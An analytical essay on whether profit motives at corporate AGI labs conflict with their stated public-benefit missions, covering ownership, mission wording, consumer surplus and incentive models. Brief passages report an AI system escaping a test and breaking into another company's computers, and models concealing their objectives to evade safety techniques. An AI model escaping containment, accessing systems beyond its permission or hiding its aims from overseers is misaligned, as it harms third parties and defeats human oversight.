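# Profit and Public Benefit in Corporate AGI Labs: Do Commercial Aims Conflict with Stated Humanitarian Goals?

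## What the labs say they are for, who owns them, and what would count as a conflict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build it, or something more capable, and most of them say they are doing so for the good of humanity. They are also businesses. Training and running the most capable models takes data centres that cost many billions of dollars, and the people who fund them expect a return. Founders, employees, investors, regulators and critics disagree about whether the public and commercial purposes conflict, partly because they interpret the facts differently and partly because they mean different things by "conflict".

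The companies do not share one definition of AGI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes two of them. The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's cloud division defines it as a system that "can perform any intellectual task that a human can". Google's definition covers only intellectual tasks, while OpenAI's also counts jobs such as nursing and plumbing. But Google's requires a system to be capable of every intellectual task, whereas OpenAI's requires it to outperform humans at only most of the work. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has used another definition, with financial consequences. Meta and Microsoft now prefer the word "superintelligence", which usually means AI that goes far beyond human performance.

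### Owners, legal forms and money

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is a for-profit company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. The lab combines DeepMind, a research company founded in 2010, with Google Brain, which began in 2011 in Google's unit for experimental projects. It owes much of its scientific fame to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But it also inherited Brain's work, which by its own account includes machine-learning systems that rank search results and serve online ads.

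Microsoft, which sells software and cloud computing, was late to build its own frontier models. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI unit. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, Microsoft's deal with OpenAI set clear limits on what he could do. In November 2025 he announced a Superintelligence Team at Microsoft. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes most of its money from advertising. PPC Land, a trade publication for marketers, puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in one recent quarter.

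Amazon is harder to classify. It makes money from AI mainly through Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other developers, including Anthropic. At the end of 2025 Amazon combined its "AGI" team with chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis, who reports to the chief executive. In July 2026 it closed its AGI Lab in San Francisco, about eighteen months after opening it, and a spokesperson said that the company was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers". The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* now appears to have overstated the closure by treating it as Amazon's exit from the race. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, describes a new Amazon model called Ergo, which customers can adapt and build into their own products, and a forecast of $220 billion in capital spending for the year. One analyst told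 Herrera that Ergo keeps Amazon competitive but does not put it ahead of its rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company. They get their money from investors and from selling subscriptions and access to their models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. It restructured in October 2025, and according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of the for-profit, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also appoints every director of the Group and can replace them at any time.

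Commentators sometimes confuse the nonprofit's ownership stake with its control. Ebrahim writes in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* that the nonprofit board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. Others own that share of the stock, but the nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's board. Whether it uses that right independently is a separate question.

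Anthropic's investors include Amazon, which has put tens of billions of dollars into it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes Anthropic's legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the trustees may not directly hold company stock.

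OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. It can take investment and pay dividends like any other company. Ebrahim points out that the board decides how to weigh the various interests and which benefits and harms to report. Michael Dorff, who directs an institute for business law, puts more trust in the form because a PBC states its commitments in a public filing, which makes them "public and durable". Elon Musk's company xAI gives reason to doubt that durability. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, in April 2023. According to the Future of Life Institute, it gave up that status in May 2024 but later claimed in court that it still had it.

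A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act for the company and those it serves, not for personal gain. A director who steers a contract to a relative's firm breaches it. Directors of an ordinary American corporation must act in the shareholders' interest, but courts leave them wide room to judge what serves that interest, so they don't have to maximize profit in every decision, as people often assume. A board can defend delaying a risky product, for example, as good for the business in the long run. A director of a public benefit corporation can also admit that a decision will lower returns and argue that the public benefit justifies it, whereas a director of an ordinary corporation must argue that the decision will ultimately benefit shareholders. Directors of a nonprofit must serve its charitable purpose.

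### What the missions promise

Most of the labs' missions fit in one sentence. Meta's comes from *Personal Superintelligence*, a short July 2025 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Microsoft's comes from *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025). For lack of a more formal statement, Amazon's comes from a job advertisement, *Technical Program Manager, AGI*.

| Source | Stated purpose | Who benefits | Who decides |
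|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "ensure AI benefits everyone and helps solve the biggest challenges facing humanity" | Everyone | Left open |
| Suleyman, for Microsoft | AI that will "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally" | People in general | Humans keep control; which humans is left open |
| Meta | "bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Everyone, as individual users | Each user, for his or her own life |
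| Amazon | "enable Amazon businesses to deliver more value to its customers and benefits humanity" | Customers, then humanity | Left open |
| OpenAI | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | All of humanity | Left open |
| Future of Life Institute, quoting Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Humanity, in the long term | Left open |

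None of these statements includes a date, and "benefit" is vague. If AI makes the world richer on average while some people lose their livelihoods, it has benefited "all of humanity" if that means the total, but not if it means each person. A free chatbot for everyone, a cure for a common disease and a cash payment to every adult would each count as success on some reading, and a company that can choose the reading afterwards will find it hard to fail. OpenAI (2026) adds five principles to its mission, the first of which is to resist the concentration of power in a few hands. The last is "adaptability", a readiness to change its positions as it learns more, so the principles do little to make the mission more specific.

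Microsoft's stated aim is more specific than most. Suleyman uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very capable systems for particular fields, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on how far they can act on their own. In the essay, he puts avoiding harm first and acceleration second. He also asks whether developers are serving AI or humanity, "and who gets to judge?", but gives no answer beyond welcoming oversight.

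In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that people hold opposing values, so no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them. He says the safest course is to give everyone their own and let people check one another. Meta would offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which Zuckerberg says will send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But what people will pay depends on how much money they have, so the richest would get the most superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of balanced power. PPC Land found that the 6,542-word essay uses the phrase "balance of power" 23 times and never uses the word "advertising".

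### How the wording changed

OpenAI's changes to its mission statement are the easiest to follow because American nonprofits must describe their mission in an annual tax return. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that the tax authority can use this description to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024.

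In its earliest tax return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also wanted to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans and capabilities openly. By the 2020 return, it had dropped the promise to share. In the 2021 return, it planned to develop and deploy the technology itself, and no longer mentioned helping the world build safe AI. The phrase "safely benefits humanity" appeared in the returns for 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025), the return for 2024, which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 17 November 2025, gives the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It omits the word "safely" and the words about financial return.

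Ebrahim, who studies how nonprofits answer to the public, reads the deletions as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. Gioino quotes OpenAI as saying that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it planned to reach that goal mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits.

OpenAI has the stronger argument about the word "safely", which had appeared in only two of its tax returns, although earlier ones did mention safe AI. The new sentence is also close to the opening of the 2018 Charter, which goes on to promise an attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI", so OpenAI may simply have matched its tax return to language it had used elsewhere for years. But OpenAI does overstate how constant its mission has been. OpenAI (2025), in a letter to California's attorney general, wrote that its founders adopted the mission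 of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the wording in its first tax returns is quite different.

The phrase about financial return is different because it described a condition under which OpenAI claimed to work, and that condition had changed. Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that, as Ebrahim recounts, would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit business. An organisation in that position needs to generate a financial return. Oddly, OpenAI kept describing itself as unconstrained by that need through its tax return for 2023, although it had opened its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and Microsoft had since invested billions. The wording stayed out of date for years, which is a good reason to give mission statements little weight in either direction and to look at decisions instead.

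Amazon's language has also changed, though recruitment copy is weak evidence. The earlier advertisement used the word "humanity", which does not appear on a careers page from August 2026, where Amazon invites applicants to "solve real-world challenges, improve lives, and open possibilities".

### Three meanings of "conflict"

Sometimes critics claim only that a lab's leaders have mixed motives. A founder might build a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis both because it will save lives and because hospitals will pay for it. We can't infer from this what the founder would do for a clinic that couldn't pay. People who run hospitals, universities and newspapers have mixed motives too, so showing that an AI company's leaders have them doesn't prove much.

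A more specific claim is that the two aims favor different choices in a particular decision. The same lab might have a new model ready to sell in March, while its safety staff want six more weeks to find out whether the model could help someone make a poison. A competitor will launch in April. Releasing in March would be better for revenue, but waiting would better serve the mission. The aims conflict here whether or not the people at the lab are sincere about the mission. When OpenAI describes a structure in which mission and commercial success "advance together", it is in effect betting that such decisions will be rare or manageable.

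"Conflict" can also mean a rule, set in advance, that one aim yields to the other. Suppose the lab's charter bars the committee that approves releases from considering revenue forecasts. If the tests are unfinished in March, the committee delays the release without weighing the lost revenue. A rule can also favor the commercial aim, as when a loan agreement lets the lender demand early repayment unless the lab launches by April.

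At least one rule of this sort exists. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), from a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. It says the most important one requires directors of the new corporation to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. The tax-return wording matters here because the rule is only as clear as the mission it refers to, and Ebrahim argues that boards will be hard to hold to account for safety when their mission does not mention it. Suleyman's placing of harm avoidance before acceleration also has the form of a standing rule, but in his essay it is a stated intention, with no body named to enforce it.

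### The costly-choice test

Companies often offer good works as evidence of good priorities, but much of this evidence is worthless because the works also raise profit. Suppose an act adds *m* to the mission and *p* to profit, and the company gives the mission a weight of *w* relative to profit. The company goes ahead if *wm* + *p* is greater than zero. When *m* and *p* are both positive, that holds for every *w* from zero upwards. A company that cares nothing for humanity and one that cares for little else will both release a free tutoring program that helps students and wins customers, so an onlooker cannot tell from the release which kind of company made it.

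If the act loses money, so that *p* = −*c*, the company goes ahead only if *w* is greater than *c*/*m*. An observer therefore learns a minimum for *w* if the company goes ahead and a maximum if it declines. A decision like this is a costly choice, meaning that the mission and the company's commercial interest favor different options, so the outcome shows which weighed more. Nobody has a unit for *m*, so the formula will not produce a score for any real company, but we can use it to identify which decisions are worth examining.

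The cost also has to be judged against the company's means. A $100 million gift from Meta would equal less than four hours of its advertising revenue, at the rate PPC Land reports. The same gift from a lab with yearly sales of $500 million would be a fifth of its revenue for the year, and a far stronger sign of what the lab cares about.

The test is harder to apply to real cases. The law may have left the company no choice. A refusal can also earn back the money it loses by attracting customers or engineers who admire it, so the test should use the cost the company could reasonably expect when it decided. People inside a lab may also disagree in good faith about what the mission recommends, so a decision that looks greedy from outside may not have felt like a trade-off to those who made it. If the lab with the model ready in March has the $500 million in yearly sales and expects to lose $50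 million by waiting six weeks, it gives up a tenth of those sales for the sake of the tests. If it waits after learning that the competitor has slipped to June and that no customer will leave in the meantime, it gives up very little, and the delay is hardly evidence of its priorities.

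## The view that profit serves the mission

The people who run the labs mostly think that making money helps them do good. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, reports that Altman believes OpenAI's mission and strong returns are compatible, though he says the mission wins if the two are ever in tension. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company has tried "to show that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially". He also concedes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Both men think profit does the mission more good than harm. They and their counterparts at other labs have four arguments for this view, about capital, use, influence and reliability, and some are much better than others.

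### Paying for frontier research

OpenAI tried donations first, so its history is the best evidence on whether they can supply enough capital. Its backers pledged $1 billion when it opened in December 2015, but OpenAI (2024), in a post on why it wanted a new corporate structure, reports receiving $137 million in cash donations, about a seventh of the pledge. Cloud companies added at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts. At first, OpenAI's researchers expected progress to come more from good ideas than from large computers. They changed their minds, and in 2019 they estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called that investment "merely petty cash" compared with what the lab would need.

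Even the $10 billion estimate was much too low. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the Japanese investor SoftBank and the chipmaker NVIDIA. That is 110 times the 2015 pledge and about 800 times the cash donations. Giving USA, an annual survey of philanthropy, estimates that Americans gave about $590 billion to charity in 2024, so matching this one round would have taken nearly a fifth of all their donations. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, accepted a similar bargain in 2014, when he and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google and gained the use of Google's computers.

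These figures show that a lab needs investors to lead, but not that humanity needs that particular lab to lead. Investors also set terms. In 2019 OpenAI capped what its investors could earn and promised the rest to the nonprofit. By the end of 2024 it wrote that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and in the 2025 restructuring it replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. OpenAI had raised the money for its mission, and to raise more it gave up the nonprofit's claim to everything above the cap. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor, answers that the nonprofit's remaining stake gains value as the company succeeds.

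Amodei replies more convincingly that somebody will build these systems anyway. A careful lab that stays out of the race, he writes, "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He also thinks safety researchers need strong models to study. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, while today's are a "gold mine". But safety researchers can study a frontier model without owning it. Amodei proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, which would cost far less than $110 billion.

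Anthropic's accounts complicate the argument further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It had reached the frontier on a net $10 billion or so of investors' money because customers were paying for much of the rest. Revenue can therefore cover more of a lab's costs than the fundraising totals suggest, but Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, which it could hardly have done as a charity.

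### What users get

OpenAI built its first product in 2020 because it needed to show investors some revenue. It now says this was when it began to deliver the benefits it had promised, without waiting for AGI. On this view, people don't keep paying for a tool that fails to help them, so sales are a check on whether a lab is doing anyone any good, a check that a grant-funded research institute lacks.

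However, sales are a poor measure of how much good a product does. In February 2026 OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. To value what the other users get, economists use consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $10 a month. If the chatbot is free, the surplus is the whole $30.

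Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated this surplus for the United States. They asked about 1,900 users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which the survey drew at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused at each amount they fitted a demand curve, and the area under it gave an average value of $124.50 a month. They then multiplied by the number of users and by twelve:

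$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

A newer survey, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, gives a higher figure of $183 billion for July 2026, up 58% from $116 billion a year earlier. The number of users grew between March and July, while the value each placed on the tools fell slightly.

For comparison, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors use an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025. If that is about right, users keep most of the value. This fits an earlier finding by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators in the late twentieth century captured only around 3% of the social returns from their inventions. However, the spending figure is a forecast from mid-2025, and sales have grown quickly since.

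The valuations behind the average also varied widely. Half of the users in March would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, while 12% refused even $500. The researchers counted no valuation above $500, so their total may be too low. But they also relied on an online survey, in which people may overstate what they would turn down.

This surplus is hard to credit to any one lab. The survey question was about losing all AI tools at once, and the average respondent used 2.6 of them. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, many of its users would move to Google's Gemini and lose little. The $183 billion is a reason to value the industry as a whole, but it is almost no help in judging whether a company should have released a particular model when it did or waited two months.

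A deeper problem is that a user's valuation leaves out the effects on everyone else. An externality is a cost or benefit of a company's action that falls on others and does not appear in its accounts. A student may value a chatbot that writes essays, but this use harms classmates whose honest grades now mean less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not count externalities, and they list addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they left out. A high valuation also doesn't prove that a product is good for the person who uses it, since many smokers would want a lot of money to go without cigarettes for a month.

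Willingness to pay also depends on having money. Defenders can reply that most people use chatbots free, and that the survey asked how much money users would accept, not how much they could afford to pay. It found only a weak link between income and valuation. This is a fair answer for existing products, at least in the United States, but it works less well for the choice of what to build next, because a company earns revenue, not consumer surplus. A company may choose to build a tool for advertising agencies over one that would save many lives among people with no money, even if the lifesaving tool would create an enormous surplus.

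### Influence on rivals and on law

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in part because they thought it cared too much about commercial products. Fortune notes the irony that their own products have sold so well. Amodei explains this pursuit of commercial success as part of a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. A frontier lab would adopt a burdensome safety practice and keep winning customers, showing that the practice is compatible with commercial success. Employees, buyers and legislators would then ask its rivals why they don't do the same, and the rivals would copy it. The plan depends on profit, because if a careful lab went bankrupt, others would conclude that they couldn't adopt its practices and stay in business. Hassabis believes that DeepMind needs a seat at the table inside Google, and he likewise hopes to change a powerful organisation by taking part in it.

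Amodei's main example is Anthropic's safety framework, the responsible scaling policy. A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said Anthropic was the first to publish one and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months.

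That overstates Anthropic's influence on other labs. Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December, but Google DeepMind did not publish one until May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, after promising governments at a summit in Seoul that they would. *Two Anthropics*, an essay on a personal blog, raises the possibility that large labs produced similar documents because they faced similar pressure from regulators. It also argues that rivals have less reason to copy a company once it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. If so, the commercial success that is supposed to give Anthropic its influence may also erode it.

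The argument still has some merit. Regulators find it easier to require a practice that a leading company already follows, because the company has shown that it is possible. California's SB 53, a 2025 law that Anthropic endorsed, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Amodei is trying the same approach with outside evaluators. Anthropic has committed to admitting them and wants governments to require its competitors to do the same. This is more than marketing, though I would not call it proof that Anthropic caused the law.

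A lab's influence can also speed up the race. When OpenAI described its effect on others in 2024, it pointed to new work on safety, but also to the "vibrant competition" from products similar to ChatGPT. That competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Amodei says that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, in part because it was unsure about setting off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, which started the race anyway and led the other labs to speed up within months. An advocate of the race to the top can answer that somebody would have released a popular chatbot sooner or later, and that Anthropic can only influence the race by being in it. That may be true, but the influence argument then becomes a claim about softening a race that the labs' own products speed up.

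### Whether safety sells

Businesses pay for systems that follow instructions and refuse improper requests, so work on controlling models can earn money. A law firm does not want a model that invents court cases, and a bank does not want one that a stranger can trick into revealing account details. OpenAI lists "higher reliability, stronger safety" among the improvements that its customers notice. Suleyman's plan for specialised systems with limited independence also looks like good business, because hospitals are cautious buyers. Cybersecurity is an encouraging precedent. Once break-ins became expensive, companies such as CrowdStrike grew large by preventing them.

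Some safety research may take years to become profitable. Amodei says that Anthropic's work on interpretability, which looks inside a model to find out why it behaves as it does, had no commercial value for about four years. The company funded it throughout and published the results for others to use. By 2025 he could see some commercial value "in the distance".

This works best for failures that customers can see. A hospital can compare two models by counting their mistakes on a thousand patient records, but it can't test whether a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. It also has little reason to pay more for the safer model, because most of the victims would be people outside the hospital.

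The developer's own incentive to prevent accidents is also too weak. Suppose an accident would do $10 trillion of damage, and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion, which is less than Anthropic's value after it listed its shares. If the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, the public's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the owners' is only $1 billion because the company can lose no more than it has. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend at most $1 billion a year to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth ten times as much to the public.

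Insurance can close such gaps when insurers charge more for dangerous conduct, as car insurers do for bad driving. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure how safe they are. Customers have little chance of measuring this themselves if Anthropic finds it hard.

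Defenders of the reliability argument reply that methods developed for small failures also help to prevent large ones, and that a near miss can alarm customers before anything worse happens. Both points have some merit. A bank that insists on a model that follows its instructions also unintentionally funds research on keeping models under control. But a model that hides its aims would pass the bank's tests, and the methods that satisfied the bank might do nothing to address this.

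Investors have not filled the gap. Anthropic warned them that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They still bought a record $81.3 billion of its shares in November, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each investor may reason that the danger will be the same whether or not they buy. Mowshowitz thinks that in its filing, Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If the company had thought investors would pay extra for that willingness, it would have advertised it.

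### Friedman's argument and its conditions

The economist Milton Friedman would have been suspicious of the labs' talk of missions. In his 1970 essay *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, he argued that executives work for the owners. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law or the firm's own interest requires is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and deciding alone how to spend the money, which is a job for elected governments. He thought a business should make as much profit as it can within "the rules of the game", by which he meant open and free competition without deception or fraud. Altman says that profit will pay for the mission, whereas Friedman held that under good rules an ordinary company needs no mission beyond profit.

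His conditions hold unevenly in AI. The labs do compete, although Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Honesty is harder to judge because outsiders can check little of what a lab claims about its models.

Friedman also assumed that owners want profit, but he allowed for exceptions. He wrote that people may set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and that its manager should then pursue that purpose. OpenAI Group and Anthropic come close to this exception because they are public benefit corporations. Anthropic disclosed that status on the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public. Shareholders who bought on those terms have little reason to complain of a tax. Friedman's complaint has more force at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which are ordinary companies.

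The most important condition, adequate regulation, is also the weakest. Friedman could leave pollution to governments because he expected them to write the rules. For the worst risks of AI, those rules are mostly missing, and Amodei's requests for new ones suggest that he agrees. Until they exist, Friedman's essay supports passing better laws, but it is no reason to assume that the most profitable course is also a safe one.

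### What this view predicts for costly choices

If profit *always* served the mission, a lab would never have to give up one for the other. In the earlier formula, *m* and *p* would always have the same sign, so the weight *w* would never matter. Anthropic would also have no use for a trust to protect its mission.

Altman and Amodei claim less than that. They expect such choices to be uncommon and promise to accept the loss when one comes. When Vanity Fair asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and its share price fell, Altman said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot". He also said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says that the company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it, and that it has already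 paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. The best-known pause came after one of its systems escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI had its reputation to repair by then, so this pause is weaker evidence of its willingness to accept losses than a pause made without outside pressure would be.

Amodei made a promise on the day Anthropic's shares began trading: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company is under "an incredible amount" of pressure and that its safety work makes things harder.

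Amodei thinks the new money will strengthen Anthropic's resolve by putting it in a stronger financial position, but his critics disagree. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react, and investors will then have reason to press the company. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its equity, an average of about $44 million each, so a 10% fall in the price after a delayed release would cost an employee with an average holding more than $4 million. If Amodei is right, Anthropic should be more willing to delay a dangerous model now than it was as a smaller private company, because it can better afford to, whereas Tallarita's argument implies that it should be less willing.

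## The view that commercial aims win

Tallarita's prediction could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. An executive can sincerely want to benefit humanity and still delay fewer models once each delay costs colleagues millions of dollars. Many critics of the labs think something like this has happened, and that money has gradually displaced public aims that were once real. Harsher critics think the missions never influenced decisions, and that the labs' leaders used them to recruit researchers, reassure governments and raise money. A private note in which a founder worries about losing control of AGI would be evidence against this harsher view. Critics who think money displaced the mission would expect to find such notes, especially old ones.

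### How pay redirects effort

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how people can neglect something they still care about. They began with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers paid this way will spend more time on the basic skills that the tests cover, and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some will cheat, as a geography teacher in South Carolina did in 1989 when she gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. When a job has several parts, pay affects which parts get attention as well as how hard people work.

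A lab has the same difficulty. Revenue arrives every month and anyone can count it, whereas much of the value of safety work lies in accidents that never happen. Suppose a manager has 100 units of effort to divide between the two. Each unit of revenue work earns her *a* in bonuses, shares and promotion. Nobody pays her for safety work, but she cares about it, and *s* units of it are worth 2*b*√*s* to her, where *b* measures how much she cares. Because of the square root, each extra unit matters to her a little less than the one before. Her total satisfaction is

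*a*(100 − *s*) + 2*b*√*s*

She does best by adding safety work until one more unit is worth the same to her as the revenue work she would give up for it. The extra unit is worth *b*/√*s* and the revenue work is worth *a*, so she stops when *b*/√*s* = *a*, which gives *s* = (*b*/*a*)².

With *b* = 5 and *a* = 1, she spends 25 units on safety. If the company's prospects improve and *a* doubles to 2, she spends 6.25 units, a quarter as much, although *b* is still 5. She could honestly tell a journalist that she cares about safety as much as ever.

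| Situation | *a* | *b* | Safety work | Revenue work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Pay for revenue work doubles | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 93.75 |
| Pay doubles, and so does her concern for safety | 2 | 10 | 25 | 75 |
| Pay doubles, but she also earns 1 for each unit of safety work | 2 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| Pay doubles, and she has 200 units of effort to direct | 2 | 5 | 6.25 | 193.75 |

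To keep safety work at 25 units, she would have to care about it twice as much as before, or her employer would have to start paying for it. A bigger team wouldn't increase safety work, because all the extra effort would go into revenue. This assumes that revenue work earns the same rate however much of it she does. In a real company the returns would eventually fall, and some of the effort would go back to safety. The numbers are also invented, so the example can help explain why safety work declines, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

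Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a more extreme result about home repairs. A homeowner can easily tell whether a contractor finished on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. In their model, the contractor willingly does a certain amount of work without extra pay and doesn't mind which parts of the job he does. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed. If work done without care is worthless, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage with no bonus. The manager in the example, by contrast, keeps doing some safety work, but only because she values it for its own sake.

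An employer can therefore protect work it can't measure by weakening the rewards for work it can. It can also split the job, giving one person the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another person the rest with a steadier wage. OpenAI did something like this with its board in 2019. According to a draft announcement in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' messages, only a minority of directors could own a stake in the new for-profit, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic's rule that its trustees may not directly hold company stock has the same purpose. But both companies pay their staff partly in equity, which strengthens the incentive that the rules for directors and trustees are meant to weaken.

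In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the case for rewarding a measurable task is stronger when work on it makes other tasks easier. If teaching an AI model to follow a bank's instructions also makes it easier to control, paying for that training gets some safety work done too. The displacement argument is therefore strongest for safety work that competes with products for the same people and computers, such as a long study of whether a model conceals its aims.

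### Equity, investors and recruits

Two of OpenAI's founders described this kind of displacement in themselves. In September 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were negotiating with Musk and Altman over turning the nonprofit into a company. Musk wanted more than half of the equity and initial control. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to the other two that they had "allowed the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" to drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about who would control AGI because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" The company didn't exist yet, so the prospect of shares alone had distracted them from a question they considered vital to the world. They noticed the mistake and raised it at the risk of losing Musk, which is some evidence that people can resist the pressure.

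Brockman testified in May that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). A 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost him about $300 million. In a 2017 journal entry, he had asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Equity should matter less in an ordinary engineer's daily work, because one engineer can hardly change the company's value. It matters more when employees act together, or when a few executives decide whether to release a model.

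Investors also add pressure, which OpenAI foresaw. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement of Microsoft's first investment. The company wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it would license some of its technology instead. Earlier that year, it had hoped to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI". By 2020 it was selling a product. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that a product would "steal focus from AI research". He also thought investors might push the lab in the wrong directions.

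Growth changes who works at a lab. In early 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI, which had about 40 people at the start of 2017, to grow to 900 by the end of 2020. He wrote that it was losing candidates "pretty much only on comp". A small nonprofit can hire people who will accept less money for the sake of the mission, but finding 900 of them is much harder. As it hires others, the average concern for safety can fall without anyone changing their mind. In the example, if the manager with *b* = 5 leaves and her successor has *b* = 4, safety work falls from 6.25 units to 4. People who care most about safety also have the strongest reason to resign over it, as several OpenAI researchers did in 2024. Still, a lab with a reputation for caution may attract people like them, and Anthropic's founders had themselves left OpenAI.

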